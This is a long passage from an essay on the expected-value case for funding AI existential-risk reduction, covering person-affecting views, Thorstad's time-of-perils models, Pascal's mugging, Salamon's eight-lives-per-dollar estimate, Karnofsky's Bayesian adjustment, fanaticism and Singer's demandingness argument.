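Greaves and MacAskill's calculation depends heavily on its largest scenarios. A 0.01 per cent chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10^32 people to the expected total, a billion billion times the Earthbound estimate. An even chance that humanity dies out soon would only halve the total. To bring it close to the Earthbound estimate, a sceptic would have to be almost certain that nobody will ever settle the galaxy, which they consider overconfident because science has found no obstacle to settlement.

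### Counting only people now alive

The same formula can be applied to only the people alive today. There are about 8 billion of them, so a programme that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation. If the programme costs $1 billion, that is $125,000 per life, much more than it costs to save a life with bednets.

How much anyone can lower a risk depends partly on how large it is to begin with. The table below is based on the assumption that spending $1 billion on AI safety removes a thousandth of the risk that AI kills everyone, however large that risk is.

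| Risk that AI kills everyone | Expected deaths among people now alive | Cost per life, present people only | Cost per life, with 10^14 future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 8,000 | $125 million | $10,000 |
| 1% | 80 million | $12,500 | $1 |
| 10% | 800 million | $1,250 | 10 cents |

If the risk is 10 per cent, work on AI is more cost-effective than bednets even if future people count for nothing. At 1 per cent, saving a life through AI work costs about three times as much as through bednets, which is still far less than the millions of dollars per life that American regulators use when weighing safety rules. At 0.0001 per cent, AI work is less cost-effective than bednets even with 10^14 future people included, and a donor would have to count on space settlement or digital minds to justify it.

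The costs in the table depend as much on the guess that $1 billion removes a thousandth of the risk as on the size of the risk. If the money removed a hundredth, every cost would fall to a tenth, and if the research achieved nothing, it would not be worthwhile however high the estimated risk.

Comparing lives rather than years of life also makes AI work look slightly better, because bednets mostly save small children, who have more years ahead of them. An EA Forum post, *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, calculated that if everyone died tomorrow, each person would lose 32.5 years on average, or 247 billion years in total for the 7.6 billion people then alive. Bostrom's figures of 40 years and six billion people give almost the same total. A child saved from malaria might gain twice the 32.5-year average.

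The date of the catastrophe matters too, since most people now alive will have died by 2100 anyway. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* also considers a less restrictive view that includes people who will exist whatever anyone does now. On that view, someone who plants a bomb with a thousand-year timer still wrongs the people it kills.

So concern about AI does not have to rest on utilitarian or longtermist premises. If the risk of extinction is around 1 per cent or more, the ordinary belief that it would be terrible for everyone to die is enough to justify treating it as a serious public problem. A person who believes in rights could also object to a company exposing billions of people to that risk without their consent, without totalling the harms and benefits. The stronger claim that AI should rank above malaria does require comparing costs and numbers of lives.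 Concern for people alive today also gives little reason to worry about a catastrophe that leaves everyone comfortable but permanently closes off better futures.

The case for asteroid defence, by contrast, does depend on counting people who have not been born. With Bostrom's 240 billion years of life in place of Matheny's long future, the $20 billion system would cost about $167,000 for each year of life saved.

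Much therefore depends on the estimate of risk, and AI has no long record on which to base one. For natural causes, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the fact that humans have survived for 200,000 years to conclude that the chance of extinction in any year is almost certainly below one in 14,000. Human-made threats are much harder to assess. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species*, points out that extinction would take events that have been very rare or have never happened, so any estimate of its probability is deeply uncertain.

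Leaving out future people can make someone less cautious. Bostrom considered a utilitarian who cares only about people now alive, and who thinks there is at least a 1 per cent chance that some of them will live long enough to enjoy the settlement of space. Those people could gain perhaps billions of years of life, but only if the technology arrives before they die of old age, so this utilitarian has to weigh safety against speed. A utilitarian who counts everyone who might ever live would nearly always accept a delay for the sake of safety.

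### Do possible people count?

Many people reject the premise that an extra good life makes the world better. The philosopher Jan Narveson distinguished making people happy from making happy people, and thought only the first was good for anyone, since a person who is never born does not miss anything. On "person-affecting" views like this one, extinction is bad almost entirely because of what it does to those who die.

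Parfit found the simplest version hard to maintain. Large social policies change who meets whom and when people have children, so within a few generations these policies change which people exist. Suppose one generation chooses a risky energy policy that causes a deadly accident centuries later. The victims would never have been born under the safer policy. If their lives were worth living, the choice was not worse for them, yet it still seems wrong.

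Adding up all good lives has its own problem, which Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. It implies that for any population of ten billion people with wonderful lives, some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit could not accept this and hoped someone would find a theory that avoided both problems, but he had not found one himself. Beckstead argued that person-affecting views have even worse difficulties and cannot plausibly defeat his case. That comparison is reasonable, but it gives little reason to be certain that we should add up the lives of unborn people.

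One compromise that appeals to many people is that there is no moral reason to create happy people, but a strong reason not to create miserable ones. In his talk *What does the future ask of us?*, Andreas Mogensen argued that, given a further assumption, even this view can make the long-run future overwhelmingly important. But the view can also undermine the case for preventing extinction, because if only future misery counts, a future without people can look better than one with both happiness and misery.

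Beckstead also argued by analogy with conservation work that, if humanity survives, making its path as good as possible matters roughly in proportion to how many people there will be. Someone could accept this without thinking that anybody ought to create more people. The argument gives much clearer support for improving the future than for preventing extinction.

### Discounting and non-utilitarian views

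Economists usually give later benefits less weight than earlier ones. Bostrom thought his conclusion could survive some discounting, but whether it does depends on the rate. Suppose humanity fills the supercluster 10,000 years from now, with 10^38 lives a century. Discounted at 0.1 per cent a year, one century of those lives counts as much as about 5 × 10^33 lives today. At 1 per cent a year, it counts for less than a hundred-thousandth of one life today.

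Most utilitarians reject discounting of this kind, because a person's suffering is just as severe if it happens later. Discounting for the chance that nobody will be alive by then is less obviously wrong. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, used a rate of 0.1 per cent a year to account for that chance.

Bostrom thought the argument could also work for people who are not utilitarians. Someone who valued friendship, noble character or beauty rather than pleasure could reach the same result, as long as they thought that more people enjoying these things made the world better. He allowed that extra people might add less and less variety, provided that some significant part of the good kept growing with their number. For views that mix utilitarian concerns with others, he said the conclusion might or might not follow, depending on those other concerns.

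Greaves and MacAskill go further and outline an argument that, under any plausible non-consequentialist theory too, the far future would determine what people ought to do in these large decisions. Many non-consequentialists would resist this conclusion. They can agree that a distant galaxy contains more value and still think that people owe more to their children, their fellow citizens or the victims of past injustice than to strangers there.

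### Cluelessness

Every action has consequences that spread for centuries, and nobody can trace more than a few of them. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. It seems particularly serious for a view that tells people to choose actions by their distant effects.

Extinction suits the longtermist argument because its main effect is easy to predict. If everyone dies in 2050, nobody will be alive in 3050. It is harder to predict whether a particular project will make extinction less likely. Toby Ord and others have opposed research on deflecting asteroids, because technology that could deflect an asteroid away from the Earth could also send one towards it. AI safety research could similarly help companies build more powerful systems sooner.

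Bednets also have unknown distant effects, so cluelessness is not simply a reason to favour ordinary charity. Greaves and MacAskill left those effects out of their comparison. They admitted that bednets might turn out to be the best way to help the far future, but doubted it. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*, Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden address this omission, using standard population models to dispute that preventing extinction is uniquely cost-effective. A child who survives malaria may have descendants, and if the population never returns to some fixed level, saving one life can add people for as long as humanity lasts.

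### High risk and the time of perils

David Thorstad granted the longtermists nearly all their moral assumptions. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he argued that the more dangerous people think the world is, the less they can expect from the far future.

In his simplest model, every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v × (1 − r)/r. This makes the future worth four times as much as a single century if the risk is 20 per cent a century, and 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

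Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survivors get this century and whatever follows, which together are worth v/r. The gain is therefore f × r × v/r, or f × v. The risk cancels out because a higher risk leaves more to remove but shortens the future in the same proportion. Even removing the century's whole risk gains only the value of one century.

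This limit does not apply to Bostrom's reduction of one percentage point, but only because he means a reduction in the chance that humanity ever fails. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, warns against confusing that total risk with the risk in one period. Reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is worth much less if the next hundred centuries are just as dangerous.

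More optimistic assumptions help, but not always by much. If each century is better than the last in a straight line, a 10 per cent cut in a 20 per cent risk is worth half the present century. A 10 per cent cut in the risk for every century at once is worth only five-ninths of one. What could make an enormous difference is a "time of perils", meaning a dangerous period followed by lasting safety. These are Thorstad's values for a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk, when the risk is 20 per cent a century during the dangerous period:

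| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, the later journal version, compares this to a person with a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend and a long life follows, it makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

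He doubted the usual reasons for expecting safety. Humanity may become wiser, but hardly enough to cut the risk a thousandfold. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but new technology can create dangers faster than wealth removes them. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, which are a tiny part of the risk. Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at one in 10,000 and the total risk at one in six.

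None of this weakens the case for reducing risk to save people alive today. When the risk is higher, more of them can be expected to die, so cutting it by the same proportion saves more people. Believing that AI is very dangerous therefore strengthens the reason to act for their sake, but it strengthens the reason to act for future people only if the danger later subsides.

Thorstad set aside the possibility that mattered most to people at the Singularity Institute, that AI itself could end the dangerous period. A superintelligence that reliably preserved human values might prevent every later catastrophe. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an EA Forum reply to Thorstad, makes this point and adds that the danger from the arrival of superintelligence may come only once, rather than every century.

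The reply also criticises the use of a single fixed rate. At Stern's 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought that rate at least ten times too high. Someone who considers Stern's rate and a tenth of it equally likely should put the chance of lasting 10,000 years at about 18 per cent, nearly all of it from the lower rate. This is a good answer to anyone certain that the risk will stay high, but it does less to show that lasting safety is likely. The reply puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10 per cent, and when a reader asked why not 0.5 or 50, the answer was "Just my subjective judgement."

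## The dispute over tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

If the future could hold 10^45 people, then a one in a trillion trillion chance of securing it is worth 10^21 lives in expectation, far more than any ordinary charity could save. Nearly any plan, however unlikely it is to work, can be justified this way by describing large enough stakes, and critics of work on AI risk have often accused its supporters of doing so. Yudkowsky had raised this problem himself in October 2007, shortly before he posted his dust specks thought experiment.

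### The mugger's threat

In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless he is given five dollars. The number has one more arrow than the 3^^^3 in the dust specks example. In the film *The Matrix*, the everyday world is a computer simulation, so the stranger is claiming to control the computer that runs ours. The mugging is named after Blaise Pascal, who argued in the seventeenth century that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven made belief in God a good bet.

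Hardly anyone would pay, because the story is almost certainly false. But near certainty is not enough to justify refusing for someone who goes strictly by expected value. If the threat has probability p of being true, refusing leads to p × 3^^^^3 deaths on average, which is less than one only when p is below 1 in 3^^^^3. Yudkowsky asked what method of reasoning would give a probability that small.

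The method he favoured did not. It is a mathematical form of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. Ray Solomonoff, who devised it, treated each hypothesis as a computer program and halved its prior probability (its probability before any evidence comes in) for every extra bit in the program:

prior probability ≈ 2^−(length of the shortest program in bits)

Suppose the mugger's story takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a story in which he is lying. That makes it about 10^301 times less likely, but 10^301 is still tiny compared with 3^^^^3. The mugger can also raise the stakes by making his story only slightly more complex. Adding another arrow might take eight more bits, which would divide the probability by 256 but multiply the number of victims by a factor too large for anyone to write out.

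A familiar answer to Pascal's original wager is that some other god might reward only atheists, so the infinite hopes cancel out. Some readers gave the same answer to the mugger, who might kill the people even if he is paid. One pointed out that, for all anybody knows, typing QWERTYUIOP could cause vast suffering outside the simulation, yet nobody avoids typing it for that reason. Another replied that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance would predict. With 3^^^^3 lives at stake, even the slightest reduction in the probability of the killings would decide the matter.

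Yudkowsky was worried about the AI he hoped to build. A person would dismiss the mugger, but a machine that followed Solomonoff's rule would calculate the expected utility and hand over the money. He had discussed a version of the problem with three colleagues in the summer of 2006 and still had no satisfactory answer, so he asked any philosophers who read the blog to try. He added that he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay. Peter de Blanc, one of the three colleagues, soon found a worse problem, which arises even without a mugger. He proved that for a reasoner of roughly this kind whose values have no upper limit, the sum that defines expected utility does not converge.

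The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the case as a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet in exchange for a promised reward. However unlikely Pascal thinks it is that the mugger will keep the promise, the mugger offers a larger finite reward to make up for it, and Pascal eventually hands over the wallet.

### Hanson's penalty

Two days after Yudkowsky's post, Robin Hanson suggested a solution in a comment that Wikipedia's article *Pascal's mugging* quotes. Other readers had proposed treating situations in which huge numbers of people get hurt as inherently improbable. Hanson thought it more promising to doubt that a random person has the power to cause one.

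Yudkowsky later called this a leverage penalty. If one person controls the fate of N others, at most about one person in N can be in that position, so anyone's prior chance of being that person is about 1/N. Multiplying N lives by 1/N leaves one life, times the probability of the rest of the story, so the mugger no longer gains by claiming a larger N.

The penalty has a strange consequence, which Yudkowsky described in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). Suppose the mugger proves his powers by tearing a hole in the sky. Hallucinations are rare, but they are vastly more common than 1 in 3^^^^3, so nothing anyone could ever see would be strong enough evidence. A person who applied the penalty strictly would have to go on refusing whatever happened. (In the original post Yudkowsky had also considered penalising hypotheses that take a lot of computing, but then distant galaxies would more likely be lights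 painted on a backdrop, which would be cheaper to compute.)

A milder version of the penalty is a problem for longtermists. If the 8 billion people now alive will decide whether 10^45 others ever exist, someone picked at random from all these people has about one chance in 10^35 of being among those who decide. A longtermist can answer that people have excellent evidence that they live on Earth before any settlement of space, while the mugger offers no evidence. That seems a good reply, but it requires the evidence to be extraordinarily reliable.

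### Eight lives per dollar

Anna Salamon, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute, gave the closing talk at the institute's New York conference of 3 and 4 October 2009. Orban (2009), in *Singularity Summit 2009*, gives its title as "How much it matters to know what matters: A back of the envelope calculation". Foresight Institute's *Yet More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit* praised it as a talk about how long to spend thinking about what to think about. The New Atlantis (2009) found it long-winded and a little absurd, but recorded her main inputs, a 7 per cent risk from AI and about 7 billion lives.

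Together these give 490 million expected deaths. To turn that into a price, Salamon needed estimates of how much research would reduce the risk and what the research would cost. She concluded that $100 of funding would save "something like 800 lives", according to a transcript that a reader quoted under a Singularity Institute (2011) appeal for donations. Half a day of somebody's time would save about the same number. Working backwards from eight lives per dollar shows what her estimates of research and cost must have amounted to:

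- 8 ÷ 7 billion is about 1.1 × 10^-9, so each dollar lowers the chance of extinction by roughly one in 900 million.
- 490 million ÷ 8 is about 61 million, so at a constant rate $61 million would remove the whole risk.
- Half a day's work counts for as much as $100, or about $50,000 for a working year.

At that rate, a dollar given to reduce AI risk would do as much good as $32,000 spent on bednets at $4,000 per life saved. The weak point is the $61 million, because donors have since spent several times that amount on AI safety and hardly anybody in the field thinks the danger has gone. The first few dollars might do far more good than later ones, but in that case the figure is of little use to a large donor.

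Salamon told her audience not to trust the calculation too far, because it contained many simplifications and guesses, and said people should redo it more carefully when the stakes might be high. She also said she had discussed it with many people and the bargain seemed robust, even if a slower arrival of powerful AI might make the figure ten times lower. When a critic brought the number up again in 2013, Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's director, disagreed that it was robust. Salamon agreed with him. She said her estimate had fallen since 2009 but was still high, and she would not call any particular calculation robust.

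People had sometimes cited her number without her caution. In the summer of 2011 the institute offered to match up to $125,000 in donations. A reader wondered in the comments on Singularity Institute's *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) whether malaria nets might be a better use of money. Somebody replied with a link to the talk, describing it as an estimate of eight lives saved per dollar donated to the institute. Peter Wildeford wrote that this was an awful lot of lives and that, if it was true, he would give his money to the institute. Another reader thought that any back-of-the-envelope calculation with such an answer was probably wrong.

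One defender restated eight lives per dollar as about a one in a billion chance of averting extinction for each dollar. At that rate, doubling the institute's budget for a year (an implied increase of around half a million dollars) would have about a one in 2,000 chance of saving everyone. The defender did not find that obviously crazy, but would not credit an organisation with so high a chance just for claiming to reduce the risk. The estimate sounds almost modest in this form, although it is equivalent to a price per life that sounds ridiculous.

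The sceptics had two main arguments. The first was that a long chain of uncertain steps becomes less likely to be right with each step. The second was that any sensible prior should make saving eight lives per dollar very improbable, so only a great deal of evidence could support the claim. A defender replied that there are many possible worlds in which small efforts have huge effects, and that anyone suspicious of such claims should explain why and check how far that reason applies to AI.

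Another commenter accepted that AI was dangerous but doubted that the institute was the best group to fund. With P for the current risk, the commenter compared two approaches:

| Approach | Chance that it succeeds | Risk if it does | Expected fall in the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institute's own Friendly AI research | 0.1% | 0.1P | 0.09% |
| Careful statistical methods within mainstream AI | 30% | 0.9P | 3% |

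On these guesses, working within the AI community does over thirty times as much good as the institute's plan, even though the plan would make AI far safer if it succeeded. Someone could therefore accept Salamon's 7 per cent figure and still decide not to donate to the institute.

*Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, which came from a workshop connected with the institute, made a similar calculation. It assumed a 10 per cent risk from AI, and supposed that 100 good papers at $100,000 each would persuade the 30 per cent of researchers who didn't take safety seriously but could be convinced. The fall in risk per dollar is then 0.1 × 0.3 ÷ $10 million, or 3 × 10^-9. The post gave the result as a little over two lives per dollar, but for 7 billion people it is 21. Intuition offers little protection against such errors, because an answer ten times too high or too low looks equally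 plausible to someone with no experience of numbers on this scale.

The writer found even two lives saved per dollar suspiciously high. A commenter said that the institute did not endorse the model, and did not expect that persuading 30 per cent of researchers would make the world nearly 30 per cent safer. If a single careless team could cause the disaster, persuading most of the others might achieve little.

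### Crowley, Karnofsky and Beckstead

A year before the fundraising thread, GiveWell readers argued about whether supporting the institute was a case of Pascal's mugging. In *Singularity Summit*, a short GiveWell post from June 2010, Holden Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and possible benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. He still didn't think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors, but he planned to attend its next conference and was willing to change his mind.

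On 16 August Paul Crowley asked him how, for someone who values total utility, even the best charity for people now alive could match one that achieved a fairly small reduction in existential risk. Ian Turner replied that this argument worked only if the charity was effective, and asked what would happen if its efforts ended life instead. Crowley answered that believers in "shut up and multiply" needed only to expect a more than negligible reduction in risk on average, not to be confident of one.

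Karnofsky was not a strict utilitarian, but he agreed with Crowley's statement taken literally. However, he saw "an enormous gulf" between it and the conclusion that existential risk charities were the best to support. He had discussed many proposals, and none had convinced him that it would do more for human survival than everyday good works, which add to the world's wealth and skills. He would have valued a project that cut the odds of a planet-wide catastrophe by 1 per cent. It bothered him that the strength of the arguments did not seem to depend on the facts about the world, the plan or the people carrying it out.

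Nick Beckstead shared some of this worry, but he thought that low odds were normal whenever many people have to act together. He compared donations with votes:

- In some swing states, one vote has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election.
- If the result significantly affects 10 million people, the voter can expect to affect one of them, which may well be worth a few minutes.
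- A cut of 1 per cent in the risk of extinction would save 70 million of the people then alive, in expectation, and so matters more than most elections.
- A 1 in 10 million chance of achieving that cut lowers the risk by one in a billion.

Beckstead thought that paying for such a small chance should not count as a Pascal's mugging, since nobody uses that term for voting in an important election. He believed that a lifetime of effective donations could lower the risk by one in a billion, though he could not prove that anyone was able to.

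Salamon had credited roughly the same effect to a single dollar. A one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction is worth seven expected lives, counting only people then alive. If a lifetime of donations came to $100,000, that would be over $14,000 a life, several times the price of saving one with bednets. Beckstead's argument therefore showed at most that such giving could be reasonable, not that it was the best use of the money, and he allowed that other things might have a higher expected return. He also noted that millions of people vote, while very few were working to prevent extinction.

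Karnofsky replied that low probabilities were not the problem. He would pay to avert a one in a billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the numbers. He used "Pascal's mugging" to mean a situation in which his only sense of the probability was that it seemed very low, so any figure he named would come from the limits of his imagination.

Beckstead suggested setting a lower bound on the probability. He could not precisely estimate the chance that the copper market would do very well in 30 years, but he was sure it was at least one in a thousand, and he thought people could set similar lower bounds for many existential risks. Karnofsky, however, was not comfortable setting any lower bound on the institute's chance of success, even 10^-(3^^^^3). If he named a higher figure, it would only be because his brain could not assign a lower one to such a vague hypothesis. He accepted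 that people who felt confident the chance was above 0.01 per cent would reach a different conclusion.

In this last exchange, Beckstead was thinking of the probability of a catastrophe, for which people can often set a rough minimum, while Karnofsky was asking about the probability that a particular organisation would prevent one. A person can be fairly sure that the probability of a catastrophe is above one in a thousand and still have no idea how likely the organisation is to prevent it, or whether the organisation does more harm than good.

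### Karnofsky's Bayesian argument

Karnofsky turned his suspicion into a formal argument in August 2011, in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)*. He began with restaurant reviews. Most people would trust an average of 4.75 stars from 200 reviews over five stars from three. The website BeerAdvocate applied the same caution to its rankings by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66, the site's average, to each beer's real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews then scored 3.97, and one with a hundred scored 4.88.

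Charities don't come with hundreds of reviews, so Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, to work out a more general rule. Suppose past experience suggests that the value of an action follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Somebody estimates the value of a new action as X, but the estimate is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of X too. Bayes's rule averages the two, giving each a weight of one over its variance:

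adjusted value = (0 × 1 + X × 1/X²) ÷ (1 + 1/X²) = X/(X² + 1)

| Claimed value, X | Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

A precise estimate of 10 moves the answer halfway, to 5, but an estimate of 10 that could easily be 0 or 20 hardly moves it. Once the claim is above 1, raising it lowers the answer, because the error grows along with the claim. On this model, a threat to kill 3^^^^3 people deserves less attention than a threat to kill one. Karnofsky also pointed out that a donor who seems cautious, and assumes a 99.99 per cent chance that such an estimate is worthless, still values it at 0.0001 × X, which grows without limit as X does.

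The formula greatly reduces Salamon's figure of eight lives per dollar. If one unit is the value of giving a dollar to buy bednets, her figure equals 32,000 units. If the error is just as large, the adjusted value is 1/32,000 of a unit, or one life for every $128 million.

Much of this depends on the bell curve. Under a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a charity 32,000 times as good as bednets is all but impossible, so the prior almost rules out Salamon's answer before anyone looks at her reasons. Karnofsky said that the argument also works with a log-normal curve, which measures charities in multiples and allows for some very good ones. If bednets are typical, one standard deviation is a factor of ten, and Salamon's estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand, then the middle of the adjusted range is one life per $1,400. This adjustment cuts her estimate of the value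 of AI work more than ten-thousandfold, but AI work still looks better than bednets.

Toby Ord agreed with the general approach. He noted that someone who scores 150 on one IQ test will probably score lower on the next, and that Giving What We Can already made such adjustments informally. But he argued that neither curve suited the case of the mugger, and that Karnofsky had conflated two questions, whether to maximise expected value and how to calculate it. Amodei, in the same GiveWell comments, thought this missed the practical point. He argued that expected value could be the right goal and still be a bad working method, because people find it so hard to estimate that rules of thumb and intuition often do better.

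Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much the choice of prior mattered even for ordinary charities. A standard reference work put the cost of saving a life by treating a parasitic disease at about $100. If that figure belongs to the best 5 per cent of charities of this kind, and the middle 95 per cent differ in cost by a factor of 10,000, a typical one saves a life for about $4,500. If they differ by a factor of ten, the typical cost is $260. Barry thought the two organisations disagreed mainly about how widely these costs vary.

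The dispute over deworming soon gave Karnofsky some support. MacAskill had recommended a deworming charity based on an estimate of $3.40 per year of healthy life, and argued that it would still be excellent at $4.60 if it wasted a quarter of its money. Soon after the post appeared, GiveWell found mistakes behind the estimate that had made deworming look about a hundred times cheaper than it was. MacAskill's allowance for a quarter of the money being wasted was far too small to cover the error, even for a treatment that doctors had used for decades.

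Critics on LessWrong said the adjustment did not answer Yudkowsky's problem, because his post uses a prior based on simplicity rather than a bell curve. Physical laws that permit enormous payoffs are hardly more complicated than laws that don't, so a simplicity prior gives enormous payoffs far more probability than Karnofsky's curve allows. They are right, so Karnofsky's argument works only for people who have reasons to prefer a prior with thinner tails. It is more persuasive as advice to donors. In a follow-up post on LessWrong, GiveWell suggested requiring charities to meet a minimum estimated cost-effectiveness, then choosing among them by the quality of the evidence.

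### Fanaticism

Philosophers now treat the mugging as one case of a wider problem, which they call fanaticism. A theory is fanatical if it ranks any certain good below a chance, however tiny, of winning a large enough prize. Maximising expected value is fanatical unless the value of the prizes has an upper limit.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, shows how hard this is to avoid. In its example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life, and the devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. That seems an excellent trade, and so does the next, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

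| Swaps | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Someone who accepts every offer gives up a certain year for practically no chance of anything. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory must be reckless, timid or non-transitive, and each option has a cost:

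- **Recklessness** means accepting that the last ticket is better than the first. The person dies at once, almost certainly, having made what the theory considers a series of good decisions. A reckless theory also has trouble resisting Pascal's original wager, since an infinite reward is larger than any finite one.
- **Timidity** means refusing a swap at some point, however much better the prize. Somewhere in the series, a slight increase in risk matters more than any possible gain.
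- **Non-transitivity** means accepting that each ticket is better than the one before it while denying that the last is better than the first. "Better than" then stops being a reliable guide to choices among more than two options.

The argument has the same structure as the chain of small steps from torture to dust specks, whose conclusion Yudkowsky accepted. In Pascal's mugging he refused to accept the result of the multiplication, and to his credit he said so. Few people have been willing to be reckless in practice, though Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, defended repeated double-or-nothing bets.

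People who take the timid view usually suppose that value has a ceiling, so that each extra life adds less as the number of lives grows. Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), argued that this has absurd results, because the value of an extra life would depend on how many good lives there have already been. A donor choosing between a safe charity and a risky one might first need to find out how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Wilkinson finds fanaticism easier to believe than this and the other consequences of rejecting it. The Egyptian example is a serious problem for people who cap the total value of the world, but less serious for people who cap only the value of the difference their own actions make.

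Bradley Monton instead defended ignoring very small probabilities altogether, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). Most people treat the mugger this way, but it is hard to decide where to draw the line. In the eighteenth century the Comte de Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, while Monton's threshold was about 1 in 2 quadrillion. Buffon's threshold would rule out voting to affect an election and nearly every donation to prevent extinction, while Monton's would allow both and still dismiss the mugger.

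Whether a risk falls below any threshold also depends on how people divide up events. A million separate risks of one in a billion add up to about one in a thousand, so a person who ignores each one can ignore a danger that matters. Petra Kosonen has shown that people who ignore small probabilities can make a series of choices that is certain to leave them worse off.

None of these costs proves that anyone should pay the mugger. MacAskill, for example, has said that it seems wrong to chase tiny chances of enormous value, even though no known theory avoids doing so without some other very counterintuitive result. The options remain in dispute. Links to *Pascal's Mugging* from October 2025 alone include *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, on bounded utility, and *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?*

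### Why AI safety advocates reject the comparison

Many people who work on AI safety agree that nobody should pay the mugger but say their case is different because the probabilities are not tiny. They often put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 10 per cent or far more. In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009), Yudkowsky complained that people had begun to call any argument with a large payoff a Pascal's wager, when the problem with the original wager is its probabilities.

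He has since said that people worried about existential risk should not argue from small chances of large effects at all. He believes that some work on the problem has at least a medium chance of helping, and that such work would be a better use of the same money than any long shot. He also considers it bad reasoning to claim that the probability could be as small as anyone likes, because the conclusion then no longer depends on the facts. Almost exactly the same reasoning had bothered Karnofsky in 2010, two years before he published a longer critique of the institute.

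Some economists also make the case for spending on AI risk without enormous numbers. Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* starts from the value American policymakers place on a life, roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. Jones finds that spending 5 per cent of output a year to reduce the risk could be justified if the danger lies within the next two decades. His baseline gives future generations no weight. For comparison, he estimates that the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of around 0.3 per cent.

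These replies work well against the charge that concern about AI is itself a mugging, but they defend individual donations less completely. If $1 billion of research removes a thousandth of the risk, as assumed earlier, and the risk is 10 per cent, a donor who gives $1,000 has one chance in ten billion of making the difference. As Beckstead's comparison with voting shows, the donor's own odds need not matter as long as the whole effort has a reasonable chance of succeeding.

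Here the whole effort has one chance in 10,000, and the thousandth is a guess. This step particularly troubled one commenter in the Singularity Institute thread, who thought that unlimited funding would lower total existential risk by only about 1 per cent. The commenter added that people judge such small figures so badly that even this might be a gross overestimate, and would have thought an estimate of 5 per cent less likely to be so far off.

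## How much an altruist should give up

If $4,000 spent on bednets saves a life, someone who lives on $50,000 a year could save one without much hardship. But the next $4,000 would save another. After ten such gifts the donor has $10,000 left, and an eleventh would still do as much good as the first. A strict utilitarian should stop only when another gift would reduce the donor's welfare by as much as it raises other people's, or would reduce later giving, for instance by making it impossible to hold down a job. By Anna Salamon's figure of eight lives per dollar, the $3 spent on a cup of coffee could have saved 24 lives.

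### Singer's argument

Peter Singer reached much the same conclusion without assuming utilitarianism. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) argued that people ought to prevent something bad whenever they can do so "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance". Most people accept this when they imagine a child drowning in a pond in front of them. Singer's example was the nine million refugees from East Bengal in late 1971. Keeping them alive for a year would have cost £464 million, or about £52 each, and governments and donors had given about £65 million.

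The principle is demanding because it treats neither distance nor the number of other people who could help as a reason to give less. A refugee ten thousand miles away has the same claim to help as a neighbour's child. Singer also rejected the argument that nobody has to give more than £5 because £5 from everyone would be enough. That would be right if everyone gave £5, but most people will give nothing, so a donor's sixth pound still prevents suffering.

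Singer also offered a moderate version, on which people need not sacrifice anything morally significant. Even this would rule out buying new clothes to look well dressed. But he thought the strong version was correct, and on that version people should give until giving another pound would cause them or their dependents as much suffering as it relieved. They would then live almost like the refugees. They should also work full time to relieve suffering, although Singer allowed that people who wear themselves out become less effective. Similarly, he thought a country that gave away 40 per cent of its output might shrink its economy so much that it gave less than if it had stopped at 25 per cent.

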